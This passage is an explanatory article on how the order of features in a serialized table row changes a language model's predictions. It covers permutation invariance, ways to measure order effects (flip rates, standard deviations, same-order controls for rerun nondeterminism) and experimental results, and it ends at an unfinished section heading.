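# Feature-order sensitivity: how the order of attributes in a prompt changes a language model's predictions

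## How a table row becomes a prompt, and why its order should not matter

Feature-order sensitivity is the tendency of a large language model to give different predictions for the same record when its features appear in a different order. A record might be a hospital's entry for one patient or a bank's entry for one loan applicant, and its features are items such as age, blood pressure or income. Language models take text as input, so someone has to write the record out and choose an order for its features. That order adds no facts about the patient or applicant, so it should not change the prediction.

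*Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) lists recent projects in which researchers use a language model to estimate property prices, forecast time series or look for anomalies in data. In all of them, the model produces the prediction itself rather than writing code for a conventional statistical method.

### One patient, two orderings

Consider an invented patient with five features. Two of them are blood tests: creatinine, which rises when the kidneys work poorly, and haemoglobin, which falls in anaemia. As sentences, the record could look like this:

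> The age is 67. The systolic blood pressure is 148 mmHg. The creatinine is 1.6 mg/dL. The haemoglobin is 11.2 g/dL. The diabetes status is yes.

Or like this:

> The diabetes status is yes. The haemoglobin is 11.2 g/dL. The creatinine is 1.6 mg/dL. The systolic blood pressure is 148 mmHg. The age is 67.

The same question follows both versions: "Does this patient need a hospital stay within the next 30 days? Yes or no?" Both versions contain the same five attribute names and values, so a doctor who had read one would learn nothing from the other.

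### From text to prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. In an example from Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o has to produce the number 0.1875 in four steps, as "0", ".", "187" and "5". Because a prediction continues the exact string in the prompt, reordering a record gives the model a different string to continue.

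For a yes-or-no question, we can compute a prediction from the model's probabilities for the permitted answers, without generating a long response. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2023) rescales these probabilities so that they add up to one. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.50, the predicted risk is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 0.375.

The alternative to reading off the model's probabilities is to let it write its answer and extract the label from the text. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova et al., 2026) compared the two methods on 32 real datasets. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.714 with written answers and 0.701 with probabilities. The gap was much wider for the smallest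 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, which scored 0.623 and 0.532 respectively.

A model can make such predictions without being given any records with known outcomes, which researchers call the zero-shot setting. More often, researchers supply some of these labelled examples in one of two ways.

In-context learning puts examples in the prompt and does not change the model's weights. The prompts of Liu and colleagues begin with a description of the task, followed by 10, 20 or 500 examples. Each example has one sentence that gives the values of ten features and another that gives the correct target value. The new record comes last, without its target value.

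Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The same team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a version of GPT-4o-mini on 4,000 records with their outcomes. The prompt for a new case then needed only the task description and the new record. On their data, the average error was 0.92 with ten examples in the prompt and 0.12 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.08 for ordinary linear regression.

The term "few-shot" can mislead because researchers use it for two different methods. Grushina and colleagues use it for putting a few examples in the prompt, while Hegselmann and colleagues use it for fine-tuning the model on a few examples.

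### Ways to write a row

Serialization means writing a table row as text so that a language model can process it. *TabLLM*, an early study by Hegselmann and colleagues, set the pattern. Its prompts consist of the serialized feature names and values followed by a task-specific question. The study compared nine ways to serialize a row and tested its main model, the 11-billion-parameter T0, on nine public datasets and on health insurance claims. The results explain why others adopted the approach. The model reached an AUC of 0.84 with no labelled examples when predicting whether people in a census dataset earn more than $50,000 a year, while XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, needed 128 examples to reach the same score.

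Here are the first two features of the invented patient in four common formats:

| Format | Text |
|---|---|
| List | - age: 67<br>- systolic blood pressure: 148 mmHg |
| Sentences | The age is 67. The systolic blood pressure is 148 mmHg. |
| JSON | {"age": 67, "systolic_bp": 148} |
| Key-value string | age:67 systolic_bp:148 |

In *TabLLM*, the sentence format did best when the model had no examples, perhaps because it resembles T0's training text. By eight examples, it no longer had an advantage over the plain list. Hegselmann and colleagues also asked other language models to turn the rows into fluent prose, which worked less well. GPT-3 added that a car was a good choice, and some rewritten records were missing features.

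Recent papers still use simple templates. In *TabXLLM*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025) write "The [feature] is [value]" for every feature and join the sentences in the order of the table's columns. *TabSHAP* (2026) uses the key-value string instead because it takes fewer tokens. The format often depends on where the table came from. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists HTML and Markdown for tables on the web, LaTeX for those in PDF documents, and JSON or key-value pairs for those in code.

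Anyone using these formats has to choose an order, even in JSON, whose standard defines an object as an unordered collection of names and values. For the list format, Hegselmann and colleagues "fixed an arbitrary ordering of the columns". They did not test another ordering in any of their nine formats. The name of one format, "List Permuted Names", suggests reordering, but that format attaches the wrong name to each value, so a patient's age might appear as a blood pressure. This changes the facts, whereas reordering keeps each name with its value.

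### Permutation invariance

The property that a reordered record calls for is permutation invariance. Let x be the record, f the model's prediction and π (pi) any rearrangement of the features. The model is permutation invariant if

f(x) = f(πx) for every reordering π.

The word "every" matters because getting the same prediction for both versions of the invented patient would show only that one of many possible reorderings had no effect.

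Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, call this "a property any tabular model should have", and older methods mostly do have it. Suppose that a hospital has fitted a regression to past patients, and that the fit gives these (invented) coefficients: 0.03 per year of age, 0.01 per mmHg of blood pressure, 0.5 per mg/dL of creatinine, −0.1 per g/dL of haemoglobin, and 0.4 for diabetes. In the first ordering the patient's score is

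2.01 + 1.48 + 0.80 − 1.12 + 0.40 = 3.57.

In the second it is

0.40 − 1.12 + 0.80 + 1.48 + 2.01 = 3.57.

The running totals differ, but the final sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If the regression then adds a constant of −4.5 and converts the result to a probability with the logistic function, the risk is about 28 per cent in both cases. Refitting the regression on a table with its columns in another order would also give each feature the same coefficient, apart from rounding in the last digits.

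Sums turn out to be more than a convenient example. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that a function on sets is permutation invariant exactly when one can write it in the form

f(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x) ).

Here φ (phi) transforms each element separately, and ρ (rho) transforms the sum of the results. The proof covers elements from any countable collection, which includes every number that a computer can store. In the regression, φ multiplies a feature's value by the coefficient for its name, and ρ adds the constant and applies the logistic function. A neural network can learn far more complicated versions of φ and ρ and stay invariant, as long as it sums the outputs of φ before applying ρ. A language model that processes a serialized record has no such step to guarantee invariance.

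Some conventional methods involve chance, so they can only be expected to give nearly the same results when the features are reordered. A random forest, for example, averages many decision trees, each trained on a random selection of the data. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the features and retrained the forest, its average error changed by 0.01 per cent. Retraining it on unchanged data with a new random seed changed the error by 0.14 per cent, so the shuffle had no effect beyond the method's ordinary randomness. Liu and colleagues compare a predictor without this stability to a calculator that gives a different sum when the same numbers are entered in a different order.

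The comparison fits their test data because they generated each target value as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so no ordering of the features could carry any information about the answer.

### How many orderings there are

A record with n features has n! orderings (n factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). The number grows very quickly:

| Features | Orderings |
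|---|---|
| 5 | 120 |
| 8 | 40,320 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10^18 |

We could try all 120 orders for the invented patient. Trying every order is already expensive with ten features, and with twenty it would take some 77,000 years for one patient, even at a million prompts per second. The datasets in *TabLLM* fall within this range, with eight features in the diabetes data and twenty in the German credit data, so a single fixed order covers a tiny share of the possibilities. Studying how a language model responds to order therefore requires working from a sample of orders.

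### Features, examples and options

The examples in a prompt can be reordered as well as the features. If the prompt shows ten past patients before the new one, their order is as arbitrary as the order of features within each record. With ten features per record, in the same order across all records, the two choices together allow about 1.3 × 10^13 prompts. Example order is also arbitrary in fine-tuning, because the training procedure still processes the examples one batch after another. Liu and colleagues therefore vary feature order and example order separately. They change feature order by shuffling the features the same way in every record, and example order by reversing the examples in the prompt or, when fine-tuning, changing the random seed that sets the training order.

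A prompt may also list options or people for the model to compare, such as the possible answers to a question or five applicants for one post. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports a test in which two models sorted short texts from three datasets into categories, and only the order of the categories in the list changed. Laya switched its answer in 62 to 77 per cent of comparisons, depending on the dataset, and Jev in 6 to 20 per cent. These rates are rough because each dataset had only 30 texts, but the gap between the models is wide.

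Comparisons between people need a slightly different standard. If a model scores five applicants and somebody shuffles the list, each applicant should keep the same score in their new position. Zaheer and colleagues call this permutation equivariance. Invariance applies to the answer to a single question, such as which applicant ranks first or what one patient's risk is.

Biloš and colleagues found that the design of Mitra, a model for tables, guarantees the same prediction whatever the order of the features. It does not guarantee the same prediction when someone renames the classes it predicts.

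### When order carries information

The argument for invariance rests on an assumption, namely that the ordering has no connection with the outcome beyond what the features already contain. In the notation of probability,

P(y | x, π) = P(y | x),

where y is the outcome. A database that exports age first for every patient meets this condition, and so does a random shuffle. Where the condition fails, a model that ignored order would throw evidence away, and a change of prediction after a reordering is no fault.

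Order does matter when it records time, as in a medical history. In *CPLLM*, Ben Shoham and Rappoport (2024) fine-tuned language models to predict a patient's next diagnosis from the sequence of earlier ones. A patient who had kidney disease before respiratory failure has a different history from one who had them in the reverse order. Their method lists the diagnoses as plain descriptions and does not need to note the visit at which each one occurred. Only a diagnosis's position in the list then shows when it occurred relative to the others, and shuffling the list would destroy that information.

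Their models did somewhat better than a logistic regression that treats the diagnoses as unordered. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare outcomes, rose from 42.1 to 45.4 per cent for acute renal failure, but only from 35.1 to 36.0 per cent for respiratory failure. It is hard to say how much of this gain came from the order, because the language models also had the wording of each diagnosis and what they had learned in pretraining, both of which the regression lacked.

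For insurance claims, *TabLLM* writes out the date of each visit along with the diagnosis. The dates preserve the chronology even if the visits are shuffled, so in principle the prediction should not change. A language model may still fail to recover the sequence from scattered dates, but such a failure would be a fault.

Whether order should matter is harder to judge in free text. In *Causal networks guiding large language models*, Alemi, Lybarger and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reproduce the output of a statistical model that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms. They point out that the order of the symptoms makes no difference in the statistical model but does in ordinary language. "Fever and chills" suggests a fever high enough to bring on chills, while "chills and fever" may mean that the fever came later. The timing also matters medically, since in their data cough tended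 to come early in the illness and fever later. The order may reflect what happened when a patient types these words, but it reflects the table's layout when software joins two cells. The resulting phrase can be identical in both cases, so the model can't determine from the phrase alone where the order came from.

Some questions depend on the order of the table, such as those asking for the content of the first row. *The Power of Order* (2026), which studies questions about whole tables, excludes these, which make up about one per cent of the questions in its benchmarks. The correct answers to the remaining questions stay the same however the data rows and columns are rearranged.

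A medical record can contain both meaningful and arbitrary order. MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital stays that Ben Shoham and Rappoport also used, gives the times of each admission and discharge but not the exact time of each diagnosis. The order of admissions is therefore part of the patient's history, but the order of diagnoses within an admission does not reliably show which came first. A fair test of order sensitivity on such a record would keep the admissions in order and shuffle only the diagnoses within each one.

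## How order effects are measured

A test of order sensitivity produces one prediction per ordering for each record. Researchers summarise these predictions in different ways, and the same set can look perfectly stable by one measure and very unstable by another. An invented example with four patients shows how this happens.

### Four patients, two orderings

A model estimates each patient's risk of needing a hospital stay, once with the features in order A and once in order B. The hospital acts on any predicted risk at or above its decision threshold of 0.20. An outcome of 1 means the patient needed a stay.

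| Patient | Outcome | Risk, order A | Risk, order B | Act? (A) | Act? (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.13 | no | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.23 | no | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.17 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.42 | yes | yes |

The mean risk is 0.2375 in both orderings. The accuracy is also three out of four both times, because the hospital misses only patient 2 with order A and only patient 3 with order B. The AUC is 1 in both orderings because patient 1, the only one who did not need a stay, always has the lowest risk. But patients 2 and 3, half of the group, get a different decision depending on the order of their features.

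Such an exact match is rare in practice, but partial cancellation is not. The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the number of decisions a reordering corrects and the number it makes wrong. If it corrects 50 decisions out of 1,000 and makes 45 others wrong, accuracy rises by half a percentage point, although 95 patients get a different decision.

### Changes in average performance

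Liu and colleagues measure sensitivity by the change in mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predictions and the true values:

sensitivity = |MAE_base − MAE_change| / MAE_base × 100%.

If we take the four patients' outcomes as the true values, the MAE is 0.5725 in order A and 0.5775 in order B. The sensitivity is therefore 0.005 / 0.5725, or 0.9 per cent, although the predicted risks of patients 2 and 3 changed by 0.05 and 0.07. The formula also ignores the sign of the change in error, so it doesn't show whether reordering made the predictions better or worse. Because it divides by the original error, the same absolute change gives a higher sensitivity for a more accurate model. A change of 0.01 is about 1 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's error with ten examples in the prompt (0.92), but 8 per cent of its error after fine-tuning (0.12).

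Papers may use different denominators when they calculate percentage changes. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) divide the change in score by the score after shuffling. In one test, GPT-4o mini judged which of two answers to a question people would prefer. Swapping the answers lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.55 to 0.48. They report a fall of 14.6 per cent, but dividing by the original score gives 12.7 per cent.

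In another test, the model judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. Its F1 score was 0.67 in both orders, and Guan and colleagues conclude that it was more stable than the larger GPT-4o. But its precision rose from 0.75 to 0.76 and its recall fell from 0.61 to 0.60, so some of its answers must have changed.

When a study tests more than two orderings, it can report the order spread, the gap between the best and worst scores. If S_k is the score in ordering k,

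order spread = max S_k − min S_k.

The gap between the scores of the best and worst orderings helps in judging how much of a published accuracy might be due to a lucky order. In the four-patient example, this gap is zero for both accuracy and AUC, because it compares totals, in which changes to individual predictions can cancel out. The gap also depends on how many orderings the researchers tried, since adding an ordering can widen it but never narrow it. A small random sample will usually miss the most harmful order, which a deliberate search may find.

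*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) defines two accuracy bounds for repeated runs of one prompt, which also work for different orderings and avoid the cancellation. The best possible accuracy counts a case as correct if any run is correct, and the worst possible accuracy counts it only if every run is. For the four patients, these are 100 and 50 per cent, a gap of 50 points, although the order spread is zero.

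### Flip rates

A flip rate counts changed decisions directly. For orderings a and b and n patients,

pairwise flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷ_i(a) ≠ ŷ_i(b)].

Here ŷ_i(a) is the predicted class for patient i under ordering a, and the bracket is 1 if the two classes differ and 0 if they match. In the example the rate is 2/4, or 50 per cent. With more than two orderings, we can average the rate over all pairs of orderings.

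The flip rate depends on the threshold. If the hospital's threshold were 0.15 or 0.30, none of the four decisions would flip, even though the predicted risks would change by the same amount. The flip rate also doesn't account for outcomes. Switching from order A to order B corrects the decision for patient 2 and makes the one for patient 3 wrong, but both count equally as flips.

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, count a case as flipped if any of K orderings gives a different answer from the others:

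any-flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷ_i(1), …, ŷ_i(K) are not all equal].

Some researchers prefer the any-flip rate because it addresses the practical question of whether a prediction can change when the order does. The drawback is that the rate can only rise as K, the number of orderings tested, grows. Suppose the model answers "yes" for a certain patient under one ordering in ten and "no" under the rest. The chance that K random orderings disagree is about 1 − 0.9^K − 0.1^K, which is 18 per cent for two orderings, 47 per cent for six and 88 per cent for twenty. The model is equally stable in all three cases, so any-flip rates are comparable only between studies that use the same K.

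The any-flip rate also doesn't distinguish between one ordering giving a different prediction and the predictions splitting evenly. The pairwise rate does: with six orderings, 5 of the 15 pairs disagree if the predictions split five to one, and 9 disagree if they split three to three.

### Variation in one person's risk

Where the model gives a risk and not only a class, we can compute its standard deviation across orderings for each patient:

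s_i = √( Σ (p_i(k) − p̄_i)² / (K − 1) ).

Here p_i(k) is the risk for patient i in ordering k, and p̄_i is that patient's mean risk over the K orderings. For the four patients, s is 0.007, 0.035, 0.049 and 0.007. Some researchers divide by K instead of K − 1, which makes the standard deviation smaller by a factor of 1.4 when there are two orderings.

The standard deviation needs no threshold, and it captures changes in predicted risk even when they don't change a decision. But a doctor can't tell from it alone whether those changes matter, because the chance of crossing a threshold also depends on the patient's mean risk. A standard deviation of 0.05 can easily change the decision for a patient whose mean risk is 0.21, but hardly ever for one at 0.60.

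A few orderings also give only a rough estimate. If the risks follow a roughly normal distribution, the standard deviation from six orderings is typically off by about a third. *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?* (Du, 2026) tested how well such estimates predict variation in new orderings. Two language models ranked lists of 20 items for users of recommendation services, with each list presented in eight orders. The correlation between each ranking's variance across two of the orders and its variance across four others ranged from −0.06 to 0.28 in the four main tests. It rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the group of four included the original two orders, because the two variances then shared data. Rankings are not risk predictions, but the result is a reason not to assume that patients whose risk is stable across two orderings will also be stable in the rest.

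### Why identical prompts can give different outputs

A prediction can also change when nobody has reordered anything. Language models normally choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If token i has the raw score y_i, its probability at temperature T is

e^(y_i / T) / Σ e^(y_j / T).

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.9, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 52 per cent at a temperature of 1, 73 per cent at 0.1 and more than 99.99 per cent at 0.01. The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of 0, so the software picks the token with the highest score.

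This removes the random choice, but the scores themselves can vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the terms in a sum can matter after all. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the company Thinking Machines Lab, became a standard reference on the problem. It illustrates the rounding with an extreme case:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1.

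Rounding alone would produce the same error every time. According to the post, as described in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the error can vary because a server usually processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same prompt may therefore get slightly different scores on a busy server and a quiet one.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect of batching on a small open model. They ran each text twice alone and then in a batch of 32. Batching changed the top-scoring token at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19 per cent, while the second solo run changed none. All 62 changes happened where the two leading scores were almost tied. A rare change can still matter in a long answer because every later token builds on it. Before they applied their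 remedy, 53.8 per cent of written solutions to school mathematics problems differed in at least one token between solo and batched runs.

When researchers compute a risk from token probabilities, small changes in the token scores directly change the risk. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), probabilities close to 0 or 1 vary less than those in between.

How often reruns change an answer depends heavily on the task. Atil and colleagues ran the same prompts ten times at temperature 0 on five models, all from 2024 or earlier. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times to 99.6 per cent of navigation questions but only 50 per cent of college mathematics questions. Its any-flip rate without any reordering was therefore 0.4 per cent for navigation and 50 per cent for college mathematics. Llama-3-8B gave identical results every time when the team ran it on their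 own hardware without the usual speed optimisations.

Anthropic warns in its documentation that results will not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0. Some newer models no longer let users control temperature. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

### The same-order control

Researchers need a same-order control to find out how much of a change comes from the order. They send the identical prompt several times and apply the same measure to the results. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty call this control "not optional" in their experiments, because without it they could not have attributed the changes to batching. Guan and colleagues ran each task in the original and shuffled orders, with and without examples, but do not report repeating an identical prompt, so some of the small differences they found could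 be variation between identical runs.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives an idea of how large the correction for run-to-run variation can be. It compared exact repeats with altered prompts, though the alterations were not specifically changes of order. At temperature 0, the share of distinct outputs from GPT-4o-mini was 0.24 for exact repeats and 0.57 for altered prompts. Without the exact repeats, the whole 0.57 would have seemed to come from the alterations.

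The control has to match the main test in everything except the order. For the any-flip rate, it needs the same number of runs, because six orderings have more chances to disagree than two repeats. The date has to match too. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dating the Model* that some systems insert the current date into the prompt without showing it to the user. GPT-5.1 got identical scores whenever they repeated a test on the same day, but its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions varied by up to 4 per cent over one week. A researcher who ran the original order on Monday and the shuffled one on Tuesday might mistake such a variation for an order effect. Alternating the two orders on the same day avoids the problem.

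When the order effect is measured as a standard deviation, the correction subtracts the rerun variance from the total variance. This works because, if reruns vary equally in every ordering, the total variance is the sum of the variance from order and the variance from reruns. For example, if a patient's predicted risk has a standard deviation of 0.05 across orderings and 0.03 across reruns, the order effect is √(0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.04. Subtracting the standard deviations directly would give 0.02, which is too low.

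Researchers who run an open model themselves can often remove the rerun variation instead of estimating it. The software that does this slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent.

### An audit with six orderings and six repeats

Paruchuri and colleagues' June 2026 audit applies the control to recent commercial models. It tests 18 models that accept both text and images, on 12 datasets. The team varied the order of answer options, evidence passages, retrieved documents, images, and mixed sequences of text and images. They did not vary the order of table features, so the audit's method is more relevant here than the rates it reports.

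For each question, the team drew six random orderings and computed the any-flip rate. When they shuffled answer options, they compared the content of the chosen option rather than its letter, because shuffling changes which letter is correct. They also removed questions that refer to an image by its position, since the correct answer may then depend on the order. This removed 52 of the 70 questions in one dataset.

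The any-flip rate, averaged over the models, ranged from 24 per cent for images to 50 per cent for mixed sequences. The most stable model, Gemini-Pro 3.1, flipped on 13.4 per cent of questions.

The team then sent the original order six times and subtracted:

order excess = any-flip rate over six orderings − any-flip rate over six repeats.

Here are the results at temperature 0 for two sets of medical questions:

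| Order varied | Model | Six orderings | Six repeats | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| Images | Gemini-Flash 3 | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| Evidence passages | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 20% | 11% | 9 points |
| Evidence passages | Gemini-Flash 3 | 21% | 15% | 6 points |

Reordering changed more answers than rerunning did in all four cases. But for Gemini-Flash 3, rerunning changed answers at about 70 per cent of the rate that reordering did. If the team had reported only the six orderings, readers would have greatly overestimated the effect of order on this model.

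These differences are quite uncertain. With 150 questions, the flip rate across orderings has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is as large as most of the excesses in the table, and the subtraction does not account for that uncertainty. The control also covers only the two Gemini models, so the rates for the other 16 are uncorrected. As a partial check, the team asked the six commercial models each question three times per ordering and took the majority answer. The flip rates stayed within 4 points of those from single calls, so rerun variation probably does not explain most of the flips in these models.

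A further problem is that any-flip rates do not add up. A question that flips on reruns already counts in full, so reordering cannot make it count more, however strong its effect. Suppose that each rerun of a prompt has a one-in-ten chance of giving the less common answer, and that reordering raises this chance to one in five. The excess then depends on how many runs the researchers chose:

| Runs | Any-flip rate, reordered | Any-flip rate, repeated | Excess |
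|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 18% | 14 points |
| 6 | 74% | 47% | 27 points |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 11 points |

The effect of order is the same in every row. Something similar may have happened when Paruchuri and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7 and above. For shuffled answer options, the excess for Gemini-Pro 3.1 shrank from 5.2 to 1.7 points on average. The swing in accuracy between orderings, corrected for rerun variation, fell proportionally much less, from 13.4 to 10.2 points. The researchers describe the subtraction as an estimate of the extra instability, not as a way to sort individual flips by cause.

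### Comparing reordering with rerunning, case by case

Liu and colleagues make the comparison separately for each case, which avoids the ceiling that limits flip rates. They run the original prompt twice and the altered prompt once. If f(x) and f′(x) are the two predictions from the original prompt and f(πx) is the prediction after reordering, then

Δ_rand = |f(x) − f′(x)| and Δ_change = |f(x) − f(πx)|.

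Δ_change is usually above zero even if order has no effect, because the reordered prompt is a new run and predictions vary between runs. Only the excess over Δ_rand is evidence of an order effect. The team tested this excess with a one-sided paired t-test across 1,000 cases. The test takes the difference d = Δ_change − Δ_rand for each case and divides the mean of d by its standard error. Pairing helps because predictions for some cases are unstable on every run, and the test compares each case with itself.

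Suppose a second run of order A gives the four patients risks of 0.12, 0.19, 0.24 and 0.40. Then Δ_rand is 0, 0.01, 0 and 0.01, while Δ_change is 0.01, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.01. Subtracting Δ_rand from Δ_change gives 0.01, 0.04, 0.07 and 0, with a mean of 0.03 and a standard error of 0.016. The t-value is 1.9, below the 2.35 needed for significance in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level with four patients. With 1,000 patients and the same mean and spread, the t-value would be 30.

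The paired test can detect effects that don't show up in the average error. In one setting, shuffling the features changed GPT-4o-mini's average error by only 0.08 per cent, but individual predictions changed significantly more than they did on a rerun.

The team tested only one shuffle of the features, so the 1,000 cases support conclusions about similar records but not about other orderings. To generalise to other orderings, researchers have to sample several of them and treat the ordering as a second source of variation.

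### Showing that a prediction is stable

A t-test that finds no significant effect does not show whether a hospital can rely on a model. The test on the four patients found no significant effect, although the model's decision flipped for two of them. With few cases, the test will find no significant effect for almost any model.

In equivalence testing, researchers presume that an effect is too large to ignore unless the data show otherwise. They first fix a bound δ (delta), the largest effect they would consider harmless, and then test whether the data rule out larger effects in either direction. At the 5 per cent level, this means checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −δ and δ. Drug regulators use the same approach to decide whether a generic drug matches the original.

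Suppose that the bound is an average excess change of 0.01 in predicted risk, and that a study finds a mean excess of 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The conclusion depends on the number of patients:

| Patients | 90% confidence interval | Significant effect? | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.010 to 0.014 | no | not shown |
| 1,000 | 0.001 to 0.003 | yes | yes |

With 1,000 patients, the order effect is real but smaller than the bound. Ten patients are too few to conclude that the model is either sensitive to feature order or stable.

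Researchers have to base the bound on how the prediction will be used, and set it before they see the results. They also need a suitable measure, because an average excess of 0.002 could mean that every patient's risk moved by 0.002, or that the risk of 20 patients in 1,000 moved by 0.10 and the rest did not change. If the prediction triggers a decision, a bound on the flip rate is more informative, such as at most one extra flip per 100 patients.

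A test with no flips doesn't show that the true flip rate is zero. If none of n independent cases flips, the 95 per cent upper limit for the true rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 cases without a flip. Paruchuri and colleagues tested whether two Gemini models were sensitive to the order in which a prompt lists the available software tools. When each request clearly called for one tool, none of 200 cases flipped, which puts the upper limit at about 1.5 per cent if the cases are independent. On a harder set of requests, the models flipped in 52 and 55 per cent of cases. Anyone claiming that a model is stable therefore has to state the kind of cases and the orderings tested, as well as the upper limit.

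## What happens when the features are reordered

The cleanest evidence on feature order comes from Liu and colleagues, who generated their own data because public datasets may have been in a language model's training data. Other researchers have reordered the features of real tables and found effects ranging from a slight loss of accuracy to a fourfold rise in error.

### Ten features without meaning

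The ten features in each record are called X0 to X9, and the target is the weighted sum mentioned earlier:

Y = β₀X₀ + β₁X₁ + … + β₉X₉ + ε.

The team drew each weight β at random between 0 and 1 and used the same weights for every record. The noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.1. The data comes in two versions, one with normally distributed feature values and one with exponentially distributed values, which are mostly small with a few large ones.

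A perfect predictor would miss only by the noise, which gives an average error of 0.1 × √(2/π), or 0.080. Linear regression did about as well. Always predicting the mean of the training targets gave an error of 1.53 on the normal data and 1.59 on the exponential data. Liu and colleagues chose such an easy task so that difficult data couldn't explain any erratic behavior by a language model.

They shuffled the features the same way in every record, so the new case always matched the examples in the prompt or the records used for fine-tuning. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Meta's open Llama-3-8B, both at temperature 0. The table gives the average error in the original order and its percentage change after the shuffle, in either direction:

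| Setting | Error, normal data | Change | Error, exponential data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 10 examples | 0.92 | 3.46% | 0.87 | 1.37% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 20 examples | 0.93 | 0.08% | 0.77 | 8.64% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 500 examples | 0.93 | 11.68% | 0.78 | 10.53% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.12 | 0.07% | 0.13 | 3.18% |
| Llama-3-8B, 10 examples | – | – | 0.79 | 5.28% |
| Llama-3-8B, 20 examples | – | – | 0.68 | 9.75% |

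The largest change in error was 11.68 per cent, or 0.11 in absolute terms. With 500 examples, GPT-4o-mini's error was 0.60 lower than that of always predicting the mean, so one shuffle changed the error by 18 per cent of that improvement. Going from 10 to 500 examples did not make the model more stable. Fine-tuning reduced the absolute effect to 0.004, which is 3.18 per cent of an error of 0.13.

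Each percentage comes from a single shuffle, so the differences between rows are not very reliable. With 20 examples and normal data, another order might have changed the error by 5 per cent instead of 0.08 per cent.

In all eight GPT-4o-mini settings, shuffling the features changed individual predictions more than rerunning the prompt did, even in the two settings where the average error changed by less than 0.1 per cent. The difference was significant at the 0.001 level, but the study does not report how much a typical prediction changed, and a statistically significant change can be small. The team did not need this test for Llama-3-8B, because reruns gave exactly the same predictions.

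### The 82 per cent figure

The 82 per cent change in GPT-4o-mini's error mentioned in the study's abstract came from renaming the features, not from reordering them. The team changed "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on, with ten examples and exponential data. The formula doesn't show whether the error rose or fell. If it rose, it went from 0.87 to 1.59, which is no better than always predicting the mean. Shuffling the features in the same setting changed the error by 1.37 per cent.

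Renaming had a larger effect than reordering in six of GPT-4o-mini's eight settings, but reordering had the larger effect on Llama-3-8B. The renaming that changed GPT-4o-mini's error by 82 per cent changed Llama's by 2.8 per cent, about half as much as the shuffle did. With 20 examples, reordering the features affected Llama more than any other change the team tried, including a new format and a reversal of the examples. A developer who knows which prompt details matter for one model therefore can't assume they matter for another.

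The separate effects of two changes do not predict their combined effect. On the exponential data, the team also combined the JSON format with a random feature order in each record. GPT-4o-mini's error changed by 8.44 per cent with 10 examples, 1.48 per cent with 20, 6.51 per cent with 500 and 0.33 per cent after fine-tuning. The change was larger than with shuffling alone in the 10-example setting and smaller in the other three.

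### Conventional models after the same shuffle

Liu and colleagues ran the same test on two conventional methods, a random forest and a multilayer perceptron (a small neural network), retraining each on the reordered data. The shuffle affected the random forest less than a new random seed did. The perceptron's error changed by 0.01 per cent after the shuffle and by the same amount with a new seed (p = 0.99).

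These figures are averages over 100 freshly generated datasets. The measure ignores direction, so increases and decreases could not cancel. GPT-4o-mini's smallest change was about seven times as large as the neural network's typical change, and its largest was more than a thousand times as large.

The neural network is the more informative comparison because its design doesn't make it permutation invariant. It has separate weights for each input position, so shuffling the features after training would make its predictions useless. But its weights are random before training, so it has no initial bias toward any position and can learn the right weight for a feature in any position. A language model starts with weights learned from ordinary text, where a word's position matters a great deal.

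### Real tables in a new order

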